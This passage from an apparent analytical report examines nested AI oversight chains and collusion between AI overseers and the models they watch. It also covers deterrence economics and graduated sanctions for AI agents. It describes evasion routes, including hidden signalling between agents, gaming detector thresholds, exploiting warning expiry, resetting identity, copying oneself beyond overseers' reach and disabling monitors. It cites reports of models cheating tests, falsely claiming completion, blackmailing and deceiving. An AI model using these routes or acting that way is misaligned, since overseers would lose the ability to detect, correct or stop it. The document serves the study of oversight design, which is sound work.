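The two cases differ in how often a Guard would beat a Houdini of the same general ability. When the task gap is 0, the Guard would win ten times out of eleven. Halving the steps raises each link's success rate from 50 to 76 per cent, so two links together succeed more often than one. Adding a third link lowers the overall chance of success. When the task gap is 400, a Guard and a Houdini of equal ability are evenly matched. No link can then do better than 50 per cent, however small the step, so a longer chain is more likely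 to fail.

Under this formula, a second link helps at a general gap of 400 points only if a Guard would beat a Houdini of equal ability at least 73 per cent of the time. Below a gap of about 240 points, a second link never helps, however easy the Guard's task. Wider gaps favour longer chains. When the Guard's task is very easy, the best number of links is roughly the general gap divided by 174, or about nine for a gap of 1,500 points. Engels and colleagues found conditions in which a chain raises the chance of success from about 5 per cent to about 95 per cent.

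An operator could also put several monitors at each link. If each link in the best chain above had two independent Guards and an alarm from either were enough, each link would hold 94 per cent of the time and the whole chain 89 per cent, up from 57.7 per cent. Shared blind spots would reduce this gain.

Engels and colleagues then put the measured slopes and starting levels of the four games into the model. The success rates below are for a general gap of 400 points and the best number of links.

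| Game | Effect of general ability on the Guard | Effect on the Houdini | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Improves | Almost none | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Improves | Improves less | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Improves slightly | Improves a lot | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Improves | Almost none | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7 per cent is by far the highest, but it is barely better than chance, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. In the other games, random play almost never wins. Wargames has the lowest rate, even though greater ability helps its Guards and hardly affects its Houdinis. A weak Guard must therefore already be losing badly to Houdinis of its own level, and smaller steps cannot fix that. Engels and colleagues recommend oversight tasks that favour the overseer from the start and in which further ability helps the overseer more than the system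 it oversees.

A developer would also have to repeat the process for each new generation of models. If failure is permanent and each round has the same chance of failing, the chance of still being in control shrinks exponentially. With a 57.7 per cent chance of success per round, it falls to 33 per cent after two rounds. Even with a 1 per cent chance of failure per round, it would fall to 50 per cent after about 69 rounds.

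### What the games leave out

These success rates are extrapolations that assume the fitted lines stay straight beyond the data. The models in the study scored between 1,103 and 1,377 on Chatbot Arena, a range of 274 points, so no Guard faced a Houdini 400 points above it. The researchers ran most of the games between February and April 2025, mainly with models from 2024 and early 2025. Even the strongest, versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are far behind current systems.

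The Houdinis were also only role-playing, because a prompt told them to deceive or escape. A model that had acquired these goals through training might behave differently. Engels and colleagues would have preferred to train models to be adversarial, but could not train the many models that developers keep private.

The researchers also did not run a whole chain. They measured single links and assumed that the links were independent, though they acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors worse or better. Shared weaknesses are bad for parallel monitors, but a chain is more likely to hold if its links tend to fail together, provided each link's reliability stays the same. Two links that each hold 76 per cent of the time both hold about 58 per cent of the time if they are independent, and 76 per cent of the time if they always fail together. The danger is that a weakness common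 to all the links makes each one less reliable than the operator believes.

The model also omits a difficult step. Each Houdini must serve as the next Guard, but catching its backdoor does not make it trustworthy. It first needs something like retraining or an examination thorough enough to justify trust, and none of the four games includes this.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) examines that missing step but does not test the chain model itself. It considers a plan in which copies of one AI agent work with human researchers to study whether the next agent is secretly pursuing its own aims. If the evidence looks good enough, the developer deploys the new agent, which then helps to assess its successor. Each assessment must therefore also establish that people will be able to judge the new agent's research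 well enough to rely on it in the next round.

Their main argument is that this could fail even if no agent tries to sabotage it. Much of the work consists of judgements that people make badly, such as how well a test in artificial conditions predicts behaviour in real ones. Training agents to win human approval removes only the errors that people notice. If an agent produces ten papers suggesting that its successor is safe, but all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how such agents behave, they provide much less evidence than they appear to. In most sciences, later work would eventually expose the mistake, but here the developer might deploy a dangerous system first. Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to start designing the measures of safety, and a flaw in one measure would then affect all the research that relies on it.

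This is an argument rather than an experiment, but the paper cites related failures in recent models. When given impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead proposes a method, with formal guarantees, for making an AI agent act cautiously while it is in use. It presents the method as a complement to research such as that of Engels and colleagues.

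Human oversight at the bottom of the chain also has problems. In the earlier experiment that Recchia and colleagues reanalysed, people who questioned the model beyond one exchange were less likely to get factual questions right. Those who succeeded may have accepted the model's answer whenever they had none themselves. This approach works as long as the model is usually right, but it cannot show them when the model is wrong.

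### Control lost between levels

Human organisations have long chains of supervision too, though superiors in them are normally more competent than their subordinates. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, modelled how control weakens along such a chain. He defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out, as van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) explain in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*. In their example, a manager correctly receives 90 per cent of the instructions from above and passes on 95 per cent of those, so that 85.5 per cent reach the worker intact. If the fraction a is the same at every step and there are n levels of staff, then:

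control lost = 1 − a^(n − 1)

This can happen even when nobody disobeys. Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett in which eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous person's drawing. The last drawing was recognisably a cat. Williamson expected some loss even when everybody wanted the same thing, and more when their goals differed.

A firm faces much the same choice as the designer of an AI chain. With 100 workers and ten subordinates per manager, it needs three levels. If each manager supervises only five people, supervision is closer but the firm needs four levels. If 90 per cent of instructions survive each of the two steps in the three-level firm, 81 per cent reach the workers. The four-level firm has three steps, so it would have to preserve about 93 per cent at each to match that.

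In 1978, Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz disputed the conclusion that such losses limit the size of firms. They argued that the number of levels sets no limit if employees cannot tell when anyone is checking them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this and cite a mathematical refutation from 1981. Even if Calvo and Wellisz were right, their argument would be of little use with an AI system that can recognise an inspection.

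*Transmission control through organizational hierarchy* analyses 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments. Control over outputs (the results of the work) passed through three levels of hierarchy with relatively little loss, but control over behaviour (how people did the work) hardly passed from one level to the next and seemed to depend on local conditions.

AI models can avoid the simplest kind of loss, because each one can receive the original instructions word for word, though they may still interpret them differently. If the findings about departments carry over, a chain should pass on requirements that someone can check in the result, such as whether a program meets its specification, more reliably than a way of behaving. That would be a serious weakness, because the chain is meant to ensure that each model behaves honestly even when nobody can check the result.

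### Overseers who side with the overseen

The losses Williamson described can occur without anyone intending to deceive. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, an early version of his 1986 article, considered supervisors who deliberately mislead their superiors. In his example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The owner cannot judge their quality on delivery, so he hires a supervisor to inspect a sample and report the number of faults.

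If all payments are visible, the owner can pay the supervisor a fixed wage, which gives the supervisor no reason to lie, and make the worker's pay depend on the supervisor's report. But if the worker can secretly reward the supervisor, both gain when the supervisor reports too few faults and they share the proceeds. In this extreme case, the owner learns nothing from the reports and would do better not to hire a supervisor. A supervisor is still somewhat useful if the owner can also observe something else that reflects the quality of the work.

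The hidden reward is usually a favour rather than money. A foreman who protects his workers gets a quiet workshop, and an official who is lenient with a defence contractor may later get a job there. Such favours depend on trust, so Tirole expected collusion to be worst where supervisors have long dealt with the people they supervise. This would explain why organisations rotate their staff, hire outside auditors and make supervisors follow fixed rules. Tirole supported the theory with examples and other people's studies but did not test it directly.

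*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes between a supervisor who misreports findings and one who accepts a reward for not looking. Both lower the chance of punishment. A false report lowers the enforcement rate, because the supervisor has recognised the violation but nothing follows, while not looking lowers coverage. An operator might catch an AI overseer's false report by rechecking the same record, but if the overseer never looked, there is no false statement to find.

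When the overseer and the governed system are both AI models, the operator controls their official rewards and can easily copy Tirole's fixed wage by not rewarding the overseer for approvals during training. Hidden rewards are harder to rule out. Two models with the same aims would not need to reward each other to collude, and an overseer that helps to train its successor could pass on its own aims. Two copies of one model might also collude without having interacted for long, because each may be able to predict what the other will do. Rotating the copies would then achieve little, but an outside auditor with different training might still help.

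Models may also be able to communicate without the operator noticing. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites research by Motwani and others in which AI agents colluded through signals hidden from an overseer. In the Hugging Face incident, an improvised message board was enough for the agents to communicate.

Collusion is a greater threat to a chain than to parallel monitors. If one honest alarm is enough, a system watched by three monitors has to win over all three, whereas a system in a chain has to win over only the overseer directly below it in ability. If it succeeds, it becomes the overseer of the next system.

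### Where the chain begins

Tirole ends his remarks on special police units that check the police by asking who will take care of the caretakers. Hurwicz's Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), starts from the Roman poet Juvenal's version of the question. If guardians need guardians, those guardians need their own, and so on without end. Letting one guardian watch several others reduces the number required, but the guardians' capacity to watch eventually runs out.

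Hurwicz nevertheless observed that societies enforce many rules reasonably well, and he looked for places where the regress could stop. Some enforcement needs no guardian. A car park can have spikes that slash the tyres of cars leaving by the wrong exit, and some communities once punished offenders by leaving them on an island without a boat. He gave more importance to people he called "intervenors", who have the power to restrain lower guardians and whose own ethical standards keep them honest. He thought such people exist but are rare, and that well-functioning societies try to choose them as judges and rulers.

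The model of Engels and colleagues assumes that the first Guard in the AI chain is a trustworthy intervenor, so any doubt about that lowers the chance that the chain holds. If the first Guard is only 90 per cent likely to be trustworthy, the best two-link chain holds 52 per cent of the time instead of 57.7 per cent. One reason to start with a weak model is that its misbehaviour may be easier to catch, which helps to establish trust in the first link. Bowkis and colleagues note that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch because they tend to write down what they intend or deceive in obvious ways. This advantage fades as the models higher up the chain become better at concealment.

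Hurwicz also distinguished the moves that a game's rules permit from all the moves that a player can physically make. Economists sometimes treat an arrangement as self-enforcing if no player can gain by switching to another permitted move. Hurwicz objected that a player might still gain by cheating. In the oversight games, a Houdini could lie to the villagers or hide a flaw in a program, because the rules permitted those moves. It could not rewrite the Guard's instructions, delete the transcript or change the score. A real system with access to its overseer's computer might be able to do all three, and the Elo ratings from these games don't measure how well it would do them.

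## How rising penalties deter, and when they do not

Catching a violation deters the next one only if the penalty makes breaking the rule a worse choice than keeping it. The usual way to work out when it does comes from the economist Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. Becker saw no need for a special theory of the criminal mind. In his account, people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time. Offenders may have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different gains and losses.

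Suppose that a party earns V by breaking a rule and C by keeping it. With probability p, the violation brings a penalty that costs the party S. On average, the violation is then worth:

(1 − p) × V + p × (V − S) = V − pS

Breaking the rule stops being attractive once V − pS is no more than C, which gives the deterrence condition:

pS ≥ V − C

To deter a violation, the expected penalty must be at least as large as the gain. If the chance of punishment is 36 per cent, the penalty must be about 2.8 times the gain.

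This condition is exact only for a party that cares only about averages. A 50 per cent chance of losing 400 and a 1 per cent chance of losing 20,000 both mean an average loss of 200, but the rare large loss will deter a party that dislikes risk more, while the frequent small one will deter a party that enjoys risk more. Becker noted that people with judicial experience generally thought the chance of conviction mattered more than the severity of the punishment. In his model, that implies offenders tend to enjoy risk. Nobody knows whether the same holds for a given AI system, so a designer would have to test how it responds to changes in p and in S separately.

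Raising the penalty S can be cheaper than raising the probability of punishment p, because police and courts cost money, while a large fine costs little more to collect than a small one. Becker thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries often punished offenders severely but caught few of them. Part of the saving can be lost, however, because judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment seems excessive, which lowers p.

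### A penalty larger than the gain

Becker remarked that if deterrence were the only aim, a government could cut offences almost at will by raising the probability of conviction, p, close to 1 and setting the penalty above the gain. He then explained why the cost usually rules this out. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same limiting case to argue for governing AI agents with sanctions. It subtracts a sanction S from what an agent earns by departing from prescribed behaviour, and proves that no agent can profit by departing on its own if S exceeds the largest gain any agent could make that way.

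The proof is correct, but it assumes that every violation is punished, so it omits p, the probability of punishment. Pierucci and colleagues list monitoring, judging the evidence and enforcement as things the institution must be able to do, but the formula doesn't allow for doing them imperfectly. With a gain of 200 and a sanction of 210, an agent that expects punishment every time will comply, but one that expects it half the time will be 95 better off on average if it commits a violation. *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (Osmond, 2026) applies the framework to financial regulation and repeats the condition without p.

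*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper with the same main title, accounts for the chance that firms are penalised. It studies a simulated market in which language models run two competing firms that make the same two products. The firms can raise their profits by each specialising in one product and leaving the other to the rival. The paper's condition for deterring this is pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the chance that observable evidence leads to an enforceable penalty within the monitoring period, S is the expected loss from fines and suspension once it does, and Δπ is the extra profit per round from dividing the market.

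The missing p also weakens Pierucci and colleagues' claim that checking an institution is easier than checking the agents in it. They argue that 1,000 agents form 499,500 pairs that might behave badly together, whereas a designer can verify the rules and sanctions once, however many agents there are, and then only has to track each agent's standing. But whether a sanction exceeds the gain depends on the agents as well as the rules. If the agents discover a more profitable violation or a better way to hide one, the earlier verification no longer holds. A more capable system is likely to do both, which raises V − C and lowers p.

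### The governance graph

Both papers put their sanctions into a governance graph, in which each node is a standing an agent can have and each arrow is a permitted move between standings. In the market, a firm can be active, warned, fined or suspended. Each arrow specifies what triggers the move, such as evidence that two firms have divided the market, and the size and duration of any sanction. A standing can also limit which actions the agent can take, so a graph can penalize violations and also remove the means to commit them.

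Pierucci and colleagues call the full set of rules the manifest, and they write each rule in a form adapted from the "grammar of institutions" that Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom published in 1995. Each rule specifies whom it governs, what action it requires, allows or forbids, when it applies, and what happens if someone breaks it (the "or else"). One rule in the market requires each firm to choose its quantities independently, or else move from active to warned if there is evidence of collusion. A written instruction in an AI agent's prompt usually lacks the "or else", so Pierucci and colleagues consider it only a norm.

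Two programs apply the manifest. The Oracle looks for violations, and the Controller carries out the consequences. In the market, the Oracle is ordinary software with fixed thresholds and no language model. It checks for firms that change their output in step, output that stays suspiciously similar, products that one firm dominates, and firms that specialise. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set it to raise few false alarms and accepted that it would miss some early violations.

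When the Oracle opens a case, a decision procedure in the manifest requests a move along one of the arrows. The Controller checks that the arrow exists, that the firm has the right standing for it and that any cooldown has ended. A cooldown is a period during which the Controller cannot repeat a move for the same agent. It stops one episode from setting off a string of identical penalties, but a violator that knows its length can tell when another violation won't bring that penalty. The Controller records each move it makes or blocks in a log whose past entries it cannot change. The Controller's checks can hold back severe penalties. The market's institution suspended firms 12 times but turned down 244 requests for suspension because the collusion had not lasted long enough.

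A graph also lets firms return to good standing. Warnings and suspensions expire after a time. A firm that is paying fines can return to active status by behaving well, or it can earn a credit for two clean rounds and spend it to lower its fine by one level. A firm can hold at most three credits, and they lose their value over ten rounds. Without a way back, a firm already at the highest fine would have less reason to stop colluding and more reason to hide it.

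Pierucci and colleagues compare three sizes of graph:

| Standings | Settings to choose | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, suspended | About 3 | Easy for agents to understand and for auditors to check | A small pricing anomaly and systematic manipulation bring the same penalty |
| Active, warned, suspended | About 9 | Separates a first violation from a repeated one, and allows closer monitoring after a warning | Little between a warning and removal |
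| Active, warned, fined, suspended | 18 or more | Adds a cost short of removal, with a separate way back from each penalty | Harder to understand and to set correctly |

Under the two-standing version, a cautious agent may avoid lawful competition for fear of suspension, while an aggressive one may accept occasional suspensions and keep breaking the rules. More standings allow finer distinctions, but these help only if they affect how agents behave. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn that every additional standing or setting gives agents something else to exploit. Pierucci and colleagues accept that some situations call for a quick choice between allowing and blocking. They give the example of online content moderation, where a slow, graduated response could permit irreversible harm.

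### A ladder in numbers

We can use the market's fines to see which steps in a series of rising penalties deter violations. The fines are 35, 75 and 100 per cent of a firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of 200 dollars. Suppose, as an invented example, that a firm earns 800 dollars in a round when it violates the rule and 600 dollars when it complies. It then gains 200 dollars from one violation.

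| Fine | Cost to the violator | Expected cost at p = 0.6 | p needed if the gain lasts one round | p needed if it lasts three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 280 | 168 | 0.71 | Impossible |
| 75% | 600 | 360 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 800 | 480 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

At p = 0.6, the 35 per cent fine does not deter a violation, because the firm expects to gain 200 and lose 168 to fines, leaving it 32 ahead. The 75 per cent fine does, because the expected loss of 360 exceeds the gain. A five-round suspension would cost the firm 3,000 in lawful profit, enough to deter the violation even if p is only about 0.07.

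Delay weakens deterrence. Suppose the firm collects the extra 200 for three rounds before the overseer acts, but the fine still depends on a single round's profit. The gain is then 600. If p is now the chance of a fine at the end of those three rounds, none of the three fines deters at p = 0.6, and the 35 per cent fine would fail even if punishment were certain. Some delay is realistic, since in the market runs that led to any enforcement, the first sanction took effect in about the fifth round on average. An overseer can correct for the delay by charging the percentage on all three rounds' profits. The 75 per cent fine then comes to 1,800, or 1,080 on average at p = 0.6, which exceeds the gain of 600.

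A fine capped at the round's profit also deters less as violations become more lucrative. If the violating firm earned 3,000 instead of 800, the 75 per cent fine could not deter it at any p, and the 100 per cent fine would deter it only if p were at least 0.8.

False alarms make deterrence harder because they reduce the reward for complying. If q is the chance that the overseer fines a compliant firm, the condition becomes:

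p × fine on a violator − q × fine on a complier ≥ V − C

In the example, a compliant firm's profit is three-quarters of a violating firm's, so p must now be higher by 0.75 × q for each fine to deter. If the overseer wrongly fines 10 per cent of compliant rounds, the required values for a one-round gain rise from 0.71, 0.33 and 0.25 to about 0.79, 0.41 and 0.33. When the fine is a fixed amount, p and q affect deterrence only through the difference between them, so an overseer that accuses compliant and violating firms equally often cannot deter anyone, however large the fine.

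In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, the economist Stigler (1974) made the same point about convicting innocent people. He also thought enforcement agencies give too little weight to the costs they impose on those they regulate. An agency that ignores the harm done by false accusations has too little reason to keep q low.

### Why start low

In the worked example, the lowest fine does not deter, and the warning before it costs the firm nothing. A designer who knew the gain and p exactly, and never made mistakes, could drop both and start with a penalty that deters. Starting low makes sense because of what the overseer doesn't know.

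An overseer risks accusing the wrong party. Suppose one firm in a hundred violates the rule in every round, and the overseer flags 60 per cent of violating rounds but also wrongly flags 2 per cent of compliant ones. After one flag, the chance that the firm is a violator is only 23 per cent, because compliant firms are far more numerous. Shutting down every firm flagged once would mostly punish innocent ones. After flags in two successive rounds the chance is 90 per cent, and after three it is 99.6 per cent. Starting with a warning and then fines lets the overseer postpone its most damaging penalties until it has better evidence.

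Stigler described the choice of penalty as a problem of statistical inference. The state wants to know a person's lasting tendency to offend but has only a sample of the person's conduct. A first offence may have been almost accidental and unlikely to recur, in which case a heavy penalty would be wasted. Longer observation gives a better estimate of that tendency and of how the person responds to penalties. The example above makes this look easier than it is, because it assumes that false alarms are independent. If a detector mistakes a firm's unusual but lawful habit for collusion, it may flag the habit every time, and three flags are then little more evidence of collusion than one.

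Low penalties for small violations also leave room for higher penalties to deter larger ones. Stigler called this marginal deterrence. If a thief loses a hand for stealing five dollars, he may as well steal 5,000. Suppose every violation carries a penalty of 800 and p is 0.6, so the expected penalty is 480. A party that can gain 500 from a small violation or 900 from a large one will choose the large one, which leaves it 420 ahead instead of 20. If the penalty is 400 for the small violation and 1,200 for the large one, the party will choose the small one, which leaves it 260 ahead instead of 180. The extra expected penalty for the larger violation must be at least as large as the extra gain from it. However, the lower penalty no longer deters parties that would gain between 240 and 480 from a small violation.

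The same reasoning applies after a first offence. An agent that faces permanent shutdown for a minor breach loses nothing more by deleting the records or disabling the monitor, and might escape punishment by doing so. It has a reason to stop only if stopping leads to a lighter penalty than continuing.

Another reason to raise penalties in steps is that the governed parties differ, as Iwasa and Lee argue in their 2013 paper, *Graduated punishment is efficient in resource management if people are heterogeneous*. The worked example shows one way these differences can matter. At p = 0.6, a fine of 280 deters every firm that would gain 168 or less. Firms with more to gain continue and face larger penalties, so the overseer uses its costly penalties only on firms that the small fine did not stop. If all firms had the same gain, the fine would not separate them in this way.

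AI systems may fit that last case better than people do. A thousand copies of one model, with the same instructions and opportunities, are likely to behave similarly. If each copy gets its own warning, the ladder would allow a thousand violations, each with a gain of 200, before the first fine. The overseer could instead treat the first copy's violation as evidence about all of them and change the whole group's standing, though one false alarm would then do far more harm.

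### The enforcement pyramid

Regulators of companies also use a version of the ladder, which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite drew as a pyramid in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). At the base, the regulator tries to persuade a company to comply. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then seeks a civil penalty, then prosecutes, then suspends the company's licence, and at the top revokes it. The pyramid narrows because the regulator should need the harsher measures less often. When the company begins to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

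Ayres and Braithwaite recommend that regulators start with persuasion because companies have mixed motives. Some managers comply because they think they should, and treating them as criminals can destroy that willingness, much as a heavy fine might turn a normally honest irrigator against the system. Others comply only when it pays, and the regulator needs stronger sanctions for them. The regulator cannot tell in advance which kind of manager it is dealing with, so it begins with persuasion and watches the response.

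Persuasion works on a calculating company only if the regulator can and will impose its most severe penalty. Suppose a company that ignores a warning faces a civil penalty, then prosecution, then the loss of its licence. If it expects the regulator to take each step half the time, it sees a 12.5 per cent chance of losing the licence. If it expects each step nine times out of ten, the chance is 73 per cent. Reluctance to take any one of the steps therefore weakens the initial warning. Making the final penalty very severe can weaken it further, because the regulator may not dare to use that penalty. Withdrawing an AI model on which hospitals and banks depend would harm many people who had done nothing wrong, and the company that runs the model would know that.

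Critics have questioned several parts of the pyramid. The legal scholar John Coffee had already described one problem, the "deterrence trap", in 1981. When detection is unlikely, the fine needed to deter a company may exceed everything it owns. If a violation earns 1 million and has a 5 per cent chance of being punished, deterring it takes a fine of 20 million, but a company with assets of 10 million can pay only half of that. Taking away its licence doesn't solve the problem if the licence is worth less than the other 10 million.

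In *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), Robert Baldwin and Julia Black objected to raising penalties one step at a time. It wastes effort when the regulator already knows that a company will not respond to persuasion, and it may be unsuitable when the possible harm is catastrophic, because the regulator may have to start near the harshest penalty. They also doubted that a regulator can easily return to milder measures, since prosecuting a company may ruin the relationship that persuasion depends on. A company's conduct may also depend more on its culture or its competitors than on anything the regulator does.

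The objection about catastrophic harm is the most serious one for AI. Ayres and Braithwaite's approach uses repeated dealings to learn what a company is like. This assumes that early violations cause only tolerable harm and that the company's response to a mild measure is informative. A capable AI system that understands the pyramid could respond well to every warning as long as it has little to gain from disobeying.

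### Violations a ladder does not stop

Both *Institutional AI* papers name threshold gaming as a weakness. If a detector reacts only above a fixed level, a violator can stay just below it. Suppose a firm colludes halfway, earns 700 a round instead of the 800 it would earn from full collusion, and never triggers the detector. It still gains 100 a round over competing, or 5,000 over 50 rounds, at no risk. One of the market's own settings shows how much room a threshold can leave. A firm can regain good standing only if a standard index of concentration is at or below 0.65. The index is the sum of the squared market shares, so with two firms it ranges from 0.5, when they split a product's sales equally, to 1, when one firm has all of them. A split of 77 to 23 meets the 0.65 limit.

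Publishing the rules helps a violator find such gaps, but a penalty can deter only those who know about it. In the market experiment, the notices to firms listed the kinds of conduct being monitored but not the detector's numerical thresholds. A capable system might still work out the thresholds by trial and error. For shared resources, Pierucci and colleagues suggest that the graph might track the total an agent has taken instead of judging each act separately, which would catch a long series of small excesses.

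Letting warnings expire creates another gap. In the market, a first warning carries no fine, and in one recorded case it was due to expire six rounds later. A firm could violate until it received a warning, comply until the warning expired and then start violating again. With a gain of 200 per violation and p = 0.6, it would commit an average of 1.67 violations per cycle, including the one that led to the warning. It would break the rule in about 22 per cent of rounds, gain an average of 43 per round and never pay a fine. Longer-lasting warnings would make this less profitable, but they would also keep mistakenly accused firms under suspicion for longer.

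A patient violator can also save its misconduct for a single large gain. Stigler noted that if each offence has a chance p of conviction, the chance of at least one conviction in n offences is 1 − (1 − p)^n, and that enforcers learn an offender's habits each time they catch him. If p is 10 per cent, someone who commits 20 offences has an 88 per cent chance of being convicted at least once. This creates a strong incentive to offend rarely and for large sums. Stigler expected enforcers to respond by working harder on large offences, which would raise p for them. But a ladder based only on repetition treats a large violation after a long clean record as a first offence. Its penalties must therefore also rise with the seriousness of the violation, as the fines at Castellón did.

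Even the highest rung can take away only what the violator still has to lose. If permanent shutdown costs a system its lawful profit of 600 a round, and it expects to run for another 100 rounds, the loss is 60,000. At p = 0.6, shutdown deters violations worth up to 36,000. If the system expects its developer to replace it after five more rounds, the figure falls to 1,800. In the original market game that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues took as their model, the agents played 50 rounds without knowing when the game would end. A developer that announces when it will retire a model gives up the protection that this uncertainty provides. These calculations also assume that the system minds losing its profit or its future.

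Irreversible violations are the basic weakness of graduated sanctions, because every penalty above the first depends on the overseer surviving earlier violations and learning from them. Castellón could tolerate some theft because each theft deprived a neighbour of only some water. A similar rate of violations would be unacceptable if each one could release a dangerous pathogen or disable a power grid. Imposing the maximum penalty for a first such act removes the penalty-free warning, but it does not raise the limit on what the violator can lose.

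Some irreversible acts also destroy the means of punishment. If a system copies itself to computers that its overseers don't control, or takes over the program that would suspend it, they can almost never punish it afterward. The threat of punishment then depends almost entirely on the chance that someone stops the attempt. A larger penalty adds little deterrence if that chance is small, and none if the system is sure it will succeed.

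The villagers of Shiwa dealt with a milder version of this problem by patrolling all night. For an AI system, the equivalent is to block the act in advance. In a governance graph, even a system in active standing must lack the permissions that such an act requires, because a restriction imposed after the first violation comes too late.

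## Making a penalty reach an AI system

When the water court at Valencia fined a farmer, it could safely assume that he wanted to keep his money, that everyone knew who he was, that he could not cancel the fine, and that the sum was too small to be worth a fight. None of these assumptions is certain to hold for an AI system. Even if every violation is penalised, the penalties may have no effect on what the system does next.

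### What a system can lose

Penalties can prevent violations by deterrence or by incapacitation. Deterrence works through a threat, so the system has to expect the penalty, connect it with the violation and prefer to avoid it. If the system has no preference for avoiding the penalty, S is zero in the deterrence condition, and even certain punishment will not deter a violation that benefits the system. Incapacitation takes away the means of committing the violation, so it works regardless of the system's preferences. For example, if an operator revokes an agent's password to a payment service, the agent can't make payments through it.

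*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes penalties for AI agents that collude, from lower scores to permanent exclusion. The table covers these and a few others.

| Lever | Deters only if the system | Incapacitates |
|---|---|---|
| Warning in the text the system reads | Takes account of the warning | No |
| Lost reward | Expects the loss and wants the reward | No |
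| Narrower permissions | Wants the access it would lose | Yes, for acts that need that access |
| Withdrawn credentials or computing power | Wants to keep working | Yes, until it finds a substitute |
| Suspension | Minds the interruption | Yes, while it lasts |
| Retraining | Wants to keep its present aims | Only if it removes an ability |
| Retirement | Wants to go on running | Yes, if no copy survives |

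A warning relies entirely on deterrence. It is text, and the system may start its next session without it unless the operator adds it again. Models also sometimes ignore such text. Pierucci and colleagues cite simulations in which models such as Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, now well behind the leading models, used blackmail and deception while acknowledging that they were breaking policy.

Lost reward works differently in training and in use. During training, a lower reward changes the model itself and makes the penalised behaviour less likely, whether or not the model predicted the loss. Idowu and colleagues suggest penalising the steps that led up to a violation as well as the violation itself. They also cite a simulation by Chica and others in which collusion between simple pricing programs fell as the penalty grew, until it almost disappeared. Those programs kept learning as they traded,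 but a language model that has finished training doesn't learn from reward in this way. A lower score affects it only if someone shows it the score and it is disposed to act on it, or if a platform gives low-scoring agents less work.

Narrower permissions, withdrawn credentials and suspension work mainly by incapacitating the agent. A platform can first confine an agent to a market with fewer partners and closer scrutiny, then exclude it for a fixed period, then bar it permanently. These steps work even on an agent that is indifferent to them, but they fail if it finds another way to do what was blocked. For example, an agent that has lost its email tool may still be able to send a message through a web browser.

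Retraining is harder to classify because it usually aims to remove the inclination to break a rule while leaving the ability intact, which would count as rehabilitation in human criminal justice. Retraining can also fail unnoticed. Pierucci and colleagues cite research in which ordinary safety training did not remove a model's deceptive behaviour and gave a false impression of safety. Good conduct after retraining is therefore weak evidence that the retraining worked.

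Whether the threat of any of these penalties deters a given system has to be tested. Pierucci and colleagues cite a study that asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. Larger models chose more consistently and were more opposed to having their values changed. Such answers suggest that a model has something like stable preferences, but they don't reliably predict how it will act when it faces a penalty. A system that strongly prefers to keep its values might obey the rules to avoid retraining, or it might try to prevent the retraining.

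### Finding the right party

An operator who wants to suspend an agent must decide what counts as the agent. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, use the term "agent instance" for an agent running for a particular user, with its own history, memory and tools. Thousands of instances may run on one model. Stopping one instance may be enough if it broke a rule because it read a malicious web page, but if the cause was a general tendency of the model, all the other instances will still have that tendency.

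Copies can also weaken deterrence. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, suggest that copies with identical goals are best described as a single decision-maker if they can coordinate. Suppose 1,000 copies share an aim and the overseer shuts down the one it caught. The group loses only a thousandth of its capacity to pursue the aim, so the violation can still be worthwhile if it helps the remaining copies.

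Penalties that rise with each violation depend on a record of earlier ones, and changing identity can erase that record. If fines begin at the third violation, an agent that gets a new identity after every second one will never pay a fine. Idowu and colleagues give the example of a developer that changes a sanctioned model by 1 per cent and releases it as a new version with a clean reputation. No agreed rule defines when an altered model becomes a different one.

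Sometimes there is no single culprit. Idowu and colleagues point out that investigators can trace a human cartel's decisions to particular people, but may be unable to tell which AI agent, or which part of its training, produced a pattern of collusion. Even when the culprits are distinct, the overseer needs good records to identify them. For example, penalising only the agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face would have required a record of what each agent did.

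Most proposed remedies give agents an identity that they can't easily shed. Chan and colleagues want a way to link an agent to a person or company, as a number plate links a car to its owner. Each instance could also have its own identifier, which would connect it to any sub-agents it creates. Existing login tokens can't do this because each works for only one service. Other parties could certify facts about the agent, such as which tools it can use, and revoke a certificate when it is no longer accurate.

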